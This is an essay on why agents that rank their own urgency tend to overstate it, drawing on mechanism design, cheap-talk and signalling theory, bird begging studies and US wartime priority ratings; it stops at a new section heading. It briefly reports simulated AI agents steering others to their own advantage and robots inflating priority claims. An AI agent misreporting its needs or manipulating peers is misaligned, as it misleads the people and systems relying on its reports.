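# When agents declare their own urgency: what keeps claims of priority honest

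## What does it mean to settle conflicts by self-declared urgency?

Self-declared urgency is a way of deciding who goes first when several agents want the same resource at the same time. Each agent states how urgent its need is, and the one that declares the greatest urgency goes first. An agent is anything that acts on its own account, such as a person, a vehicle, a robot or a computer program. The resource can be a doorway, a stretch of road or a minute of computing time. The method works if the claims are true, but the agents that make the claims also benefit from them.

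Delivery robots are a convenient example. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Camron Bridgford, a consultant who had worked on a trial of such robots, recalls eating outside a Miami restaurant when two of them met on the pavement and blocked each other. One finally had to back out. Robots in a standoff like this could have different owners, since in West Hollywood, for example, two companies run delivery robots under agreements with the city.

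Now suppose the robots could exchange messages. One carries soup, the other an inhaler for someone short of breath, and the passage fits one robot at a time. Each sends a number for how much it would lose by waiting, and the robot with the higher number goes first. The actual loss is the robot's **urgency**, the number it sends is its **claim**, whether or not it is true, and its place in the resulting order is its **priority**. Each robot stores its own urgency in memory but can't look up the other's, so nothing in the arrangement makes its claim match its urgency.

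Singh and Chandra (2025), in *FACA*, built a similar system for robots that meet at small gaps. When two robots are on course to collide, each queries a language model (a program that generates text), and the robots trade messages about their missions until they agree whose task matters more. In a sample exchange, one robot is taking a patient to hospital and the other is bringing equipment for emergency surgery. Both declare the highest possible priority. They break the tie by comparing distances, 3.1 km against 5.8 km, and the robot with farther to go yields. The robots also report these distances themselves, so the whole procedure depends on their honesty, which Singh and Chandra assume even though each robot pursues its own objective.

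### Why ask the agents at all?

A designer can avoid false claims of urgency by not asking robots how urgent their tasks are. The simplest way is to fix the order in advance. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) uses such a rule as a baseline. Whenever the software predicts a conflict between two robots, Robot 1 goes and Robot 2 stops or withdraws to a waiting point, regardless of what either is carrying. Another option is first come, first served. Chakravarty, in *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets*, describes a reservation system in which robots queue for a parking spot or charger strictly in order of arrival. A robot gains nothing by lying about its urgency under either rule, but an urgent delivery such as the inhaler also gets no priority over the soup.

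A third possibility is for somebody other than the robots to do the ranking. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* describes a system for robots of different makes in Singapore's public hospitals. A central planner assigns priority levels to tasks, so an urgent delivery of medicine overrides a delivery of drinks. This is sensible when the planner has the facts it needs, as it does when comparing medicine with drinks. Two deliveries of medicine are harder to rank, because the planner may have no record that one patient got worse five minutes ago, even though the nurse who sent the robot knows.

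Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made this point more generally, about whole economies. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and is scattered among the people on the spot. It changes from day to day and is lost when turned into statistics for a central office. The economic problem is how to make good use of resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Hayek was arguing for prices and against central planning, but one can accept his account of the problem without accepting his solution. If urgency is knowledge of this kind, a scheduler can use it only by getting it from the agents.

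*Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags* (2026) measured how much physical robots moving goods benefited from information about how urgent each item was. With this information, the robots served urgent items in a significantly better order, and throughput stayed within 1.2% of what it had been without it. Giving urgency too much weight, however, could send several robots towards the same urgent items and make their movement less efficient. The information in the experiment was also correct, so the results don't show what happens when the source of the information wants its own item moved first.

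In working systems it can be hard to tell who decides how urgent a task is. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *RMF Core Overview* describes the foundation's open software for letting fleets under different managers share a building. When the traffic schedule shows a coming conflict, each fleet manager proposes routes, and a "third-party judge", a component that the installer provides, picks among them. A participant with an emergency may deliberately post a conflict to force a negotiation, and the installer can set the judge to always favour the high-priority participant. Slides from Changi General Hospital explain that the judge might add up the delays to all the tasks, perhaps weighting each by its importance, and take the plan with the lowest total. This is central ranking if the hospital provides the weights, but self-declared urgency if each fleet provides its own.

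### Mechanisms and incentives

Economists call such an arrangement a **mechanism**. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), an explainer for that year's economics award, traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Here the messages are claims of urgency and the outcome is an order of service, sometimes with payments or penalties attached. For example, "the higher claim goes first, and a coin toss breaks ties" is a complete mechanism.

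A strategy is a plan for what to claim at each level of urgency. An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, because all the agents might prefer another set of strategies but be unable to reach it by changing one at a time.

A mechanism is **incentive-compatible** if an agent does best by claiming its true urgency. Many reasonable-looking mechanisms fail this test. In the Nobel explainer's example, the seller and buyer of a piano each state what it is worth to them, and if the buyer's figure is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller does better by slightly overstating the piano's value to her, because she risks losing only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a higher price on all the others.

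The last term is **externality**, the loss that one agent's priority imposes on others. If the soup goes first, the person who needs the inhaler has to wait, even though they had no part in the claim that the soup was urgent. True claims cause externalities too, since the soup gets cold if the inhaler goes first, but that loss is smaller. A good order of service keeps these losses as small as possible, but a self-interested agent ignores them.

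### A two-agent example

Remedies can be compared using a small numerical example. In each round, two agents need the same resource, and only one can use it first. Each agent's urgency is 9 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, independently of the other agent and of earlier rounds. Each agent claims an urgency of 1 or 9. The higher claim wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The yield of a round is the urgency of the agent that goes first, because that is the loss the rule has prevented.

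The set-up resembles, but is simpler than, the model in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022). That model also pairs agents at random, lets the highest bid win and settles ties by coin toss. In its main case, urgency is usually 1 and occasionally 10, and an agent that yields loses an amount equal to its urgency. Its agents bid from a limited stock of credits and can often see an urgent day coming, whereas the agents here have no credits and nothing to plan for.

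When two agents meet, both have urgency 9 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and both have urgency 1 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. With the remaining probability of 6/16, one has urgency 9 and the other has urgency 1.

| Urgencies | Probability | Yield if both claim honestly | Yield if both always claim 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 1/16 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 and 1 | 6/16 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 9/16 | 1 | 1 |
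| Average | | 4.5 | 3 |

With honest claims, the average is (1 × 9 + 6 × 9 + 9 × 1)/16 = 72/16 = 4.5. If both agents always claim 9, every round is a tie. In a mixed meeting, the coin picks the urgent agent half the time, for an average of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the overall average drops to (1 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 9 × 1)/16 = 48/16 = 3.

No rule can do better than 4.5, since honest claims already put the more urgent agent first in every mixed meeting. Elokda and colleagues use the same kind of upper limit in their model, set by an all-knowing "benevolent dictator" who can see everybody's urgency. Their baseline is a coin toss for every meeting, which here gives exactly 3. When both agents always claim 9, the result is also 3, so the messages add nothing.

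The entire gap of 1.5 comes from the mixed meetings, because in the other two rows it makes no difference who goes first. The two agents together have 6 units at stake in an average round. They lose 1.5 of these if both claim honestly, which is the least possible when one agent must always wait, and 3 if both always claim 9. But claiming 9 carries no penalty and can only improve an agent's own chance of going first, so an agent that cares only about its own service will do it.

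### What urgency inflation is not

**Urgency inflation** means claiming more urgency than one has, and also the loss of meaning in urgency claims when many agents do this. Several other problems look similar from the outside.

Asking for too much of a resource is different from overstating urgency. Chakravarty sketches a future version of the reservation system in which a robot requests a charger for a set period, such as 3:00 to 4:00. A robot that books the hour but needs only twenty minutes wastes forty minutes of charging time, even if it reports its urgency accurately. A robot can also overstate its urgency and then use the charger for exactly as long as it should. A shorter maximum booking would reduce the wasted time but wouldn't stop robots from overstating their urgency.

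A robot can also make a false claim by honest error. If its battery gauge is faulty, it may claim 9 because it has calculated its urgency as 9. A fine for false claims won't fix the gauge, so the designer needs a better one. An observer who sees a single wrong claim often can't tell whether it is an error or an exaggeration. Elokda and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to detect untruthful reports when urgency is private and changes over time.

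Some agents have no motive to exaggerate because they all want the same thing. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) distinguishes a team, whose members minimise one common cost, from a game in which each member minimises its own. In the two-agent example, suppose both agents score the yield of the round, whoever produces it, and an agent with urgency 1 faces an honest partner. If the agent claims 1, the expected yield is 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1 = 3. If it claims 9, it forces a coin toss against a partner with urgency 9, which lowers the expected yield, and so its own expected score, to 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) proves a similar result for forecasters. If they all receive the same reward, based on their pooled information, each does best by reporting truthfully when the others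 do. A drawback is that a forecaster who contributes nothing receives the same reward.

Robots with a single owner need not be a team. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the vehicles all belong to one carrier, but each considers only its own travel costs and ignores the congestion it causes for the rest. Whether agents are a team depends on the objective the designer gives each of them, and in robotics research that objective is often an individual one. A standard simulated warehouse rewards each robot separately by default, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) had to sum those rewards to make the robots a team. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) uses a simulator that can give robots a common reward, separate rewards, or a mixture with weight α on a robot's own reward and 1 − α on everybody else's. In the two-agent example, an agent that falsely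 claims 9 against an honest partner gains 0.5 on average while the partner loses 1.5, so with the mixed reward, lying benefits the claimant once α is above 3/4.

Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) ran into the competitive version in *PRIMAL*, while training simulated robots to find their way through crowded spaces. Robots that learned a fully selfish policy hurried to their own goals and then stayed there, even when blocking others. Moving aside would have ended the episode sooner and given every robot a higher reward, so some of this was a failure of learning, not just a conflict of interest. Rewarding nearby robots jointly made no noticeable difference. The team got cooperative behaviour by combining a penalty for blocking with demonstrations from an expert planner and harder training environments.

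Those robots sent no messages, so they had no opportunity to lie. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates AI agents that do communicate and that take jobs to earn the energy they need. When competing, they used the discussion phase partly to steer the others to their own advantage, but they seemed to treat it more as shared input to the decision when they had a common objective. The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026) come closer to self-declared urgency because each has its own deadline, and they bid and argue for places in a queue.

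## Why does a free claim of urgency stop meaning anything?

In the two-agent example, an agent with urgency 1 has to choose between claiming 1 and claiming 9 before it knows what the other agent will claim, but the other agent's claim turns out not to affect which choice is better.

Suppose the other agent claims 1. If this agent honestly claims 1 too, they tie and it goes first half the time, but if it claims 9, it always goes first. Going first saves it a loss of 1, so the false claim gains it 0.5 on average.

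If the other agent claims 9, an honest claim of 1 is sure to lose, while a claim of 9 leads to a coin toss. Claiming 9 raises the chance of going first from 0 to 1/2, and the gain is again 0.5.

For an agent with urgency 9, the chances change in the same way, but it has nine times as much at stake, so claiming 9 instead of 1 gains it 4.5 either way. Claiming 9 is therefore an agent's best choice whatever its own urgency and whatever the other agent claims. Game theorists call such a strategy **dominant**. When every agent has one, the only equilibrium is for all of them to use it, so both agents always claim 9. Someone who receives a 9 learns nothing from it, and the probability that the sender is urgent is still 1/4.

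The false claim harms the other agent, assumed here to be honest. A quarter of the time, that agent has urgency 9 and would have won against an agent with urgency 1. The false claim cuts its chance of winning from 1 to 1/2, an average loss of 4.5. The rest of the time it has urgency 1, and its chance falls from 1/2 to 0, an average loss of 0.5. Its overall average loss is 1/4 × 4.5 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 1.5, three times what the liar gained.

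The next table gives the loss that an agent avoids in an average round, before anyone knows how urgent its task will be.

| | Partner is honest | Partner always claims 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| Agent always claims 9 | 2.625 | 1.5 |

In both columns, the agent does 0.375 better if it always claims 9, because it gains 0.5 in the three-quarters of rounds in which it has anything to exaggerate. But if both agents do this, they get 1.5 each, when honesty would have given them 2.25 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

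The scheduler can't fix this by interpreting the claims differently. If it lets the lower claim go first, everyone claims 1. More generally, let q(m) be an agent's chance of going first after it sends message m. An agent with urgency u expects to save u × q(m), and since u is positive, every agent picks the message with the highest q, whatever its urgency. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) uses the same argument in a model of reassurance between parties in conflict. Every type of sender in that model wants more cooperation from the receiver, so the receiver can't tell them apart by their free messages.

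### How much can free messages convey?

Economists use the term **cheap talk** for messages that are free to send, bind no one and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, she tells the firm the truth. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be able, because she would make it either way.

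Messages can be uninformative even when the speaker and listener have the same interests. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to choose messages with care. They think this is implausible between people who share a language and an interest in using it. In the contest for a doorway, though, the incentives alone are enough to make claims of urgency meaningless.

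In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed the case between these extremes, where the speaker wants the listener to believe a value somewhat higher than the true one. They showed that the speaker in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

A charger can illustrate the problem, although here the robot's private information is how long it needs to charge, not how urgently. Suppose it needs anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes, with all lengths equally likely. The scheduler aims to grant exactly the time needed, the robot aims to get 6 minutes more, and each considers it worse to get either more or less than its target. Exact reports can't work, because if the scheduler granted the time reported, a robot that needed 20 minutes would report 26, and if the scheduler started deducting 6 minutes,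 the robot would report 32.

Robots will report truthfully if they can send only two coarse messages, "short" for needs under 18 minutes and "long" for needs over 18. The scheduler grants each robot the average need in its group, which is 9 minutes or 39. A robot that needs 10 minutes would like 16, so it truthfully sends "short" because 9 is much closer to 16 than 39 is. A robot that needs exactly 18 would like 24, which is 15 minutes from either grant, so it is indifferent. The robots still want to exaggerate, but one with a short need can do so only by sending "long", and 39 minutes is further from what it wants than 9 is.

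The numbers follow from a formula in the lecture notes of Wolitzky (2024), *Cheap Talk*. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the robot's bias, here 24 minutes. If the bias is under 5 minutes, three messages can work. At 15 minutes or more, not even two can work, and the robot's reports convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel concluded more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

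A contest over one slot is close to the worst case for honest claims because every robot prefers to go first, however urgent its task, so no exaggeration goes too far. At a charger, by contrast, a robot that overstates its need can waste its own time by staying too long. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses an official who wants a politician to take the highest possible action whatever the facts are, and finds that in a single round the official's messages carry no information. If the two meet repeatedly, the politician can do much better, because future responses can depend on past messages.

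The doorway case is only close to the worst. The worst is a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain from honesty even in advance. Before the two agents at the doorway learn their urgencies, both would prefer honest claims, at 2.25 each, to inflated ones, at 1.5. But that common interest stops governing an agent's choice once it learns that its urgency is 1 and has to send a number.

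Free messages can also remain credible when an agent uses them to rank its own needs. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by calling both goods excellent. But it earns the same whichever one the buyer takes, so it can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a delivery company with two robots waiting at a doorway can credibly report which of them is in more of a hurry, but not that either is in more of a hurry than a competitor's robot.

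### Claims that cost something

Suppose a claim of 9 uses up time or battery worth c to the agent, whether or not it goes first. The claim is worth 4.5 to an agent with urgency 9 and 0.5 to an agent with urgency 1. If c is between 0.5 and 4.5, the urgent agent claims 9, the other agent claims 1, and both claims are true again.

This is **costly signalling**. It works only if making the claim is worth the cost for agents whose need is truly urgent and not for the others. In the example, the cost is the same for everyone and the benefit differs. It can also work when the benefit is the same and the cost differs, as in the economist Michael Spence's account of education as a signal of ability, where less able people find it too costly to imitate the more able. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* shows that even a very small difference in costs, if it is of the right kind, can make otherwise uninformative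 messages carry some information.

Honest agents also lose c whenever they claim urgency. Each of the two agents has urgency 9 a quarter of the time, so together they lose c/2 in an average round. Honest claims raise the average yield from 3 to 4.5 before this loss. If c is just above 0.5, the agents lose about 0.25 and keep most of the improvement. If c is 3, they lose 1.5 and do no better than by tossing a coin. If c is between 3 and 4.5, the claims are still honest, but the agents would be better off without them.

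Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, found the same problem in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a biological model. One animal holds an indivisible resource, and a relative that may or may not need it can signal need by giving up some of its own fitness. To be believable, the signal must reduce the sender's fitness by at least as much as a healthy relative would gain by lying. That minimum doesn't depend on how common need is, but the value of the information does, so under some conditions both animals would do better with no signals at all. Similarly, in the two-agent example, if agents had urgency 9 more than 7/8 of the time, agents with different urgencies would meet so rarely that even the least wasteful honest signal would waste more than it saved.

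### Nestlings that beg for food

The biologist H. C. J. Godfray published the most influential model of this kind in 1991. In it, a nestling knows how hungry it is but its parent does not. The two also disagree about how much food the nestling should get, because the parent has other offspring to raise, now or later, and the nestling cares about them less than the parent does.

*One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) presents a version of the model with Godfray's numbers. Each unit of food given to the chick lowers the parent's fitness, meaning its expected reproductive success, by 0.08 units. The parent shares half its genes with the chick, so it counts the chick's gains at half their value and wants to keep feeding until a further unit would add only 0.16 to the chick's fitness. The chick counts the parent's losses at half their value for a similar reason, and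 would keep eating until a further unit added only 0.04.

Begging can close this gap if the chick loses something by doing it. Suppose the chick loses 0.12 from the extra begging needed to get one more unit of food. It then stops asking when a unit is worth 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, which is where the parent wants it to stop. Chicks in worse condition reach that point later and beg more, so the parent can judge their hunger from the begging. As in the two-agent example, a given signal carries the same loss for everyone, and the needy accept a larger loss because they have more to gain.

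This honesty can be very wasteful. Bergstrom and Lachmann examined a related model in which need varies continuously, and compared costly signals with having the donor guess. Both parties did better with guessing whenever their relatedness was below about 0.82, which includes parents and offspring, whose relatedness is normally 0.5.

It is also unclear whether begging harms nestlings much. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 58 spotless starling nestlings from 29 nests. For two days, the researchers made one of each pair beg 3.7 times as long as the other for the same amount of food. They found no significant effect on any of 14 measures, including weight gain, stress hormone and several markers of immune function. Earlier experiments had found weaker immune responses in chicks that begged more, but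 in many of them the researchers had also handled or stimulated those chicks more, which could itself have caused stress. The starling experiment does not rule out other harms. Loud begging may attract predators or take food from siblings, and some harms may affect only well-fed chicks that beg as though they were starving.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that the cost to honest signallers has no bearing on whether honesty is stable, and can be zero or even negative. Honesty requires only that a lie cost the signaller more than it gains. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, therefore reject the handicap principle, the popular idea that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and argue that biologists misread Godfray's model as support for it.

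In the two-agent example, a penalty of 0.6 that applied only to false claims would keep the agents honest, and no agent would ever incur it. But it is hard to penalize false claims without also penalizing true ones.

Relatives may not need any such cost to stay honest. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that free signals between them can be honest, because a liar partly shares the harm it does to the other animal. But *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* finds that this is likely to be stable only if need varies a great deal. The two-agent example shows why. If each agent counts the other's losses at half their value, an agent that lies to an honest partner gains 0.5 and loses 0.75, so it tells the truth. If the urgency of 9 were 3 instead, the harm to the partner would drop from 1.5 to 0.75. The liar would count only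 0.375 of that, which is less than the 0.5 it gains, so it would lie.

Even when begging is honest, it may not convey much. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) found in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* that starling nestlings begged harder the longer they had gone without food. But posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long that was, and reliably distinguished only the hungriest nestlings from the least hungry. These signals look more like the coarse messages in the charger example than like Godfray's exact ones.

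### What if some agents are simply honest?

The dominance argument assumes that agents lie whenever it pays, but people often don't. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less and doubt each other less than game theory predicts. They cite a 1995 experiment in which bargainers who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested bargainers, and infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

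The theory can account for this by assuming that agents dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses a model in which lying lowers an agent's payoff. This model falls between one tradition in which agents can hide information but not lie about it and another, begun by Crawford and Sobel, in which lying carries no penalty. In the two-agent example, a lie gains an agent 0.5, so the agent tells the truth if its dislike of lying is greater than that. Honesty therefore depends on the stakes. If every urgency were a hundred times larger, the same lie would gain 50, and the same dislike of lying might no longer prevent it.

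Robots have no such scruples by default, though a manufacturer could program them in. But the owner of a delivery fleet faces the same payoffs as its robots. If another supplier's software claims 9 every time and delivers sooner, the owner has a reason to switch.

Suppose a share h of agents always tells the truth, the rest always claim 9, and agents meet at random. An honest agent then avoids an average loss of 1.125 + 1.125h per round, and an exaggerator avoids 1.5 + 1.125h.

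| Share of honest agents | Chance that a claim of 9 is true | Honest agent avoids | Exaggerator avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 2.14 | 2.51 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| 33% | 33% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 27% | 1.24 | 1.61 |

Honest agents preserve some of the meaning of an urgency claim. When 90% of agents are honest, a claim of 9 is true about three times in four, and the order of service is much better than random.

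Honest agents also lose out when others exaggerate. In a population of 100 with ten exaggerators, the 90 honest agents lose about 10.1 per round in total compared with universal honesty. The ten exaggerators gain about 2.6 of that, and the remaining 7.5 benefits no one. Exaggerators fall below the 2.25 they would have had under universal honesty only when more than a third of agents exaggerate. Much of the damage comes when honest agents' needs are most urgent, since an honest agent with urgency 9 loses 4.5 on average each time it meets a false claim.

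Once fewer than a third of agents are honest, the honest ones do worse than the 1.5 they would get from a coin toss with no claims at all. Whatever the share of honest agents, an exaggerator does better than an honest one by 0.375. If agents copy whichever strategy does better, or owners buy whichever software does better, honesty declines from any starting point.

Evidence from birds only partly fits this. Caro, West and Griffin compared about 60 species in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* and found that offspring signalled their need less honestly when they had siblings to compete with or when their parents were likely to breed again. They also found that offspring were less honest when future siblings were likely to be less closely related, but *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* disputes the role of kinship. Competition appears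 to reduce honesty even within families, whose members have more reason to spare each other than two delivery companies do.

A more dependable remedy has to change the payoff, so that an agent with urgency 1 no longer gains 0.5 by claiming 9 while an agent with urgency 9 still finds the claim worth making. There are several ways to do it:

- a price, so that an agent gives up something of value with each urgent claim;
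- a limit, so that an urgent claim made today leaves one fewer for a real emergency;
- a check, so that some false claims come to light and bring a penalty;
- a credential, so that only agents with proof from an authority can make the claim;
- a drawback attached to the priority itself, so that an agent with no need for speed prefers the ordinary service.

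## What happened when organisations let people rate their own urgency?

Early in the Second World War, every order for war goods in the United States carried a rating of its declared urgency, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe the original scale as three letters, A, B and C, each with ten numbered bands, so that A-1 came before A-2 and every A came before any B.

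The officials who rated contracts had little reason to choose anything but A-1. An official who chose a lower rating could expect to be blamed if the goods came late, whereas an unnecessary A-1 delayed only other people's contracts.

Contractors added to the problem because they could pass their ratings on. A company with a contract for tanks could put its own rating on its orders for steel and motors, and its suppliers could do the same with their own orders. Under the Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Priorities Instructions* (1942), a buyer did this by endorsing a certification on the purchase order. The board could cancel a rating that broke the rules and refer serious cases for prosecution. But *Defensive War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war, explains that a contractor with an A rating could apply it to any material he judged he needed, and most contractors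 put A-1 on everything.

In November 1941, by Landon-Lane and Rockoff's dating, the authorities split A-1 into ten ranks, from A-1-a to A-1-j. By February 1942, the directive that set routine ratings for military orders used only these ten ranks, so everything it listed belonged to what had once been the top band. Officials then added AA ratings, and AAA above those. In June 1942, manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week.

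By then people called a high rating a "hunting license", because it let a manufacturer look for materials but didn't mean there were any. Exaggeration was only part of the reason. *Defensive War* reports that the government placed over $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had produced in its best year. Even an honest ranking would have left many of those orders waiting. The ratings also had no expiry date, so old claims stayed in the queue alongside new ones.

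### Why higher ranks didn't help

A new top rank helps only while somebody keeps ordinary tasks out of it, as the two-agent example shows. If both agents always claim 9 and the scheduler adds a claim of 10 for real emergencies, an agent with urgency 1 can claim 10 and be sure to go first, where before it had to toss a coin. It gains 0.5, the same as it gained from its original lie. The other agent has the same reason to claim 10, so they soon tie again and the average yield is still 3.

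Even the most urgent projects had to keep raising their priority ratings. The Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that built the atomic bomb, recorded that it did so to keep up with a "gradual inflation of priorities". Its general rating started lower in the AA band in July 1942, rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and reached AA-1 in July 1944. Officials kept this rating level with those of other war construction to avoid drawing attention to the secret project, but from September 1942 the District could also give individual orders an AAA rating when it could justify one.

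*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, describes component makers who had more orders rated AA-1 than they could fill and had to take them in the order they arrived. The Navy could therefore get electrical equipment for ships it wouldn't launch for another year, while the Army waited for equipment it needed at once.

Many of the people making these claims probably believed them. According to *Full Tide of War*, few supply officers knew or cared about any programme but their own, and each was convinced that his was the most pressing. Some tried to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Reviewers found some shipyards holding steel they couldn't use for 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. As with the robot's faulty battery gauge, a penalty for lying wouldn't have helped, but a review by someone who could compare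 programmes might have.

Military communications have a similar scale, with four levels of precedence: routine, priority, immediate and flash. Senders tend to raise the precedence of their messages in a crisis, which is also when the lines are busiest. One remedy is to define the top level narrowly. The US Department of Commerce's rules for government and emergency calls reserve flash for matters such as the command of forces essential to defence, or intelligence essential to national survival. Flash messages go ahead of all others and are handled in order of arrival, so the level would be of little use if everyone used it. The definition gives a supervisor grounds to object to a trivial flash message, but someone still has to check the messages and object.

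### From ranks to quantities

The War Production Board, which took charge of war industry in January 1942, first tried to fix the system with the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their orders and ratings, their stocks, and the materials they would need in the coming months. The board added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply, and told each plant how much it could buy over the next three months. Prime contractors, the companies that dealt directly with the government, could no longer rate their own purchases of raw materials.

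The plan exposed large surplus stocks, but it was demanding for everyone involved. Component makers often didn't know what their products would be used in, and critics warned that a plant could have to close if its form went missing. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier history that attributes the plan's disappointing results to too few staff, too little preparation time and opposition within the board.

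In November 1942, the board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked in stages:

1. The armed services and other large users, known as claimant agencies, told the board how much of each metal they needed. There were seven agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by that August.
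2. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and allotted each agency an amount.
3. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors.
4. Each share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket, and the mills supplied metal against it.

Cheating was a crime punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The board gave allotments directly to makers of goods for the open market.

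Under this plan, a high rating no longer got anyone more metal. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history favourable to the plan, says the plan's revolutionary step was to give all approved programmes equal standing once the board had divided up the metals. The board could also add up the tons on the tickets it issued and compare the total with the supply, whereas it had no such way to tell when it had issued too many A-1 ratings.

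The agencies could still exaggerate how much they needed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943, in millions of short tons for steel and millions of pounds for the other metals.

| Metal | Expected supply | Agencies' requests | Requests above supply by | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.4 | 19.6 | 27% | 16.7 | 15.9 |
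| Alloy steel | 2.41 | 2.94 | 22% | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 345 | 450 | 31% | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 20% | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 3% | 728 | 686 |

The agencies had good reason to ask for too much, because they expected the board to cut their requests. The board granted about 85% of the carbon steel they requested. An agency that needs 100 tons and expects a 15% cut can get its 100 tons by asking for 118. If every agency does this, the board has to make deeper cuts, and the agencies have reason to ask for even more the next time.

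Some of the excess was real demand, since one purpose of the plan was to force cuts in overly ambitious programmes. But the agencies then passed on only 91% to 96% of the metal they received, which suggests that they hadn't needed it all. They may have overstated their needs, but they may also have held back reserves for emergencies, found metal elsewhere or needed less than they had expected.

A clearer case is the office in Dayton, Ohio, that allocated certain aluminium parts for aircraft. It kept what one history calls a "double set of books", which Landon-Lane and Rockoff take to mean that it overstated its needs to get a larger allotment. Bringing the reported needs into line with production took two quarters.

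Components such as valves and motors stayed under the old ratings, and agencies overstated how many they needed and how soon, partly to spur production. From February 1943, the board controlled delivery schedules for the scarcest components. It also called in the agencies to justify their orders by naming the finished products the parts were for and giving realistic dates. A year later, it simplified the procedure because the paperwork had become unworkable.

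### Did the Controlled Materials Plan win the war?

Many historians have thought it very nearly did. American munitions output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943 at constant prices, and Eliot Janeway's influential 1951 account credited the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual figures don't show the order of events. Output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by the month the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests indicate that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Between those dates, only ammunition output began to grow faster, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan was in operation. They think high profits and the time it takes to build factories explain the boom better.

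Landon-Lane and Rockoff found it harder to rule out that the plan saved materials or labour without raising output much. In merchant shipbuilding, for example, output per hour rose by about 12% between the start of compulsory rationing and the peak. They treat this rise as an upper limit on the plan's contribution and attribute most of it to long production runs.

Their case on timing is strong. It makes the plan a poor test of whether rationing reduces exaggeration, though it doesn't vindicate the old ratings, which both they and *Industrial Mobilization* regard as a failure. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and output then fell because orders did. Agencies have less to gain by overstating their needs when there is nearly enough for everyone. Landon-Lane and Rockoff likewise argue that the rating scale eventually stopped growing because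 materials had become abundant.

### Claims on a shared budget in the laboratory

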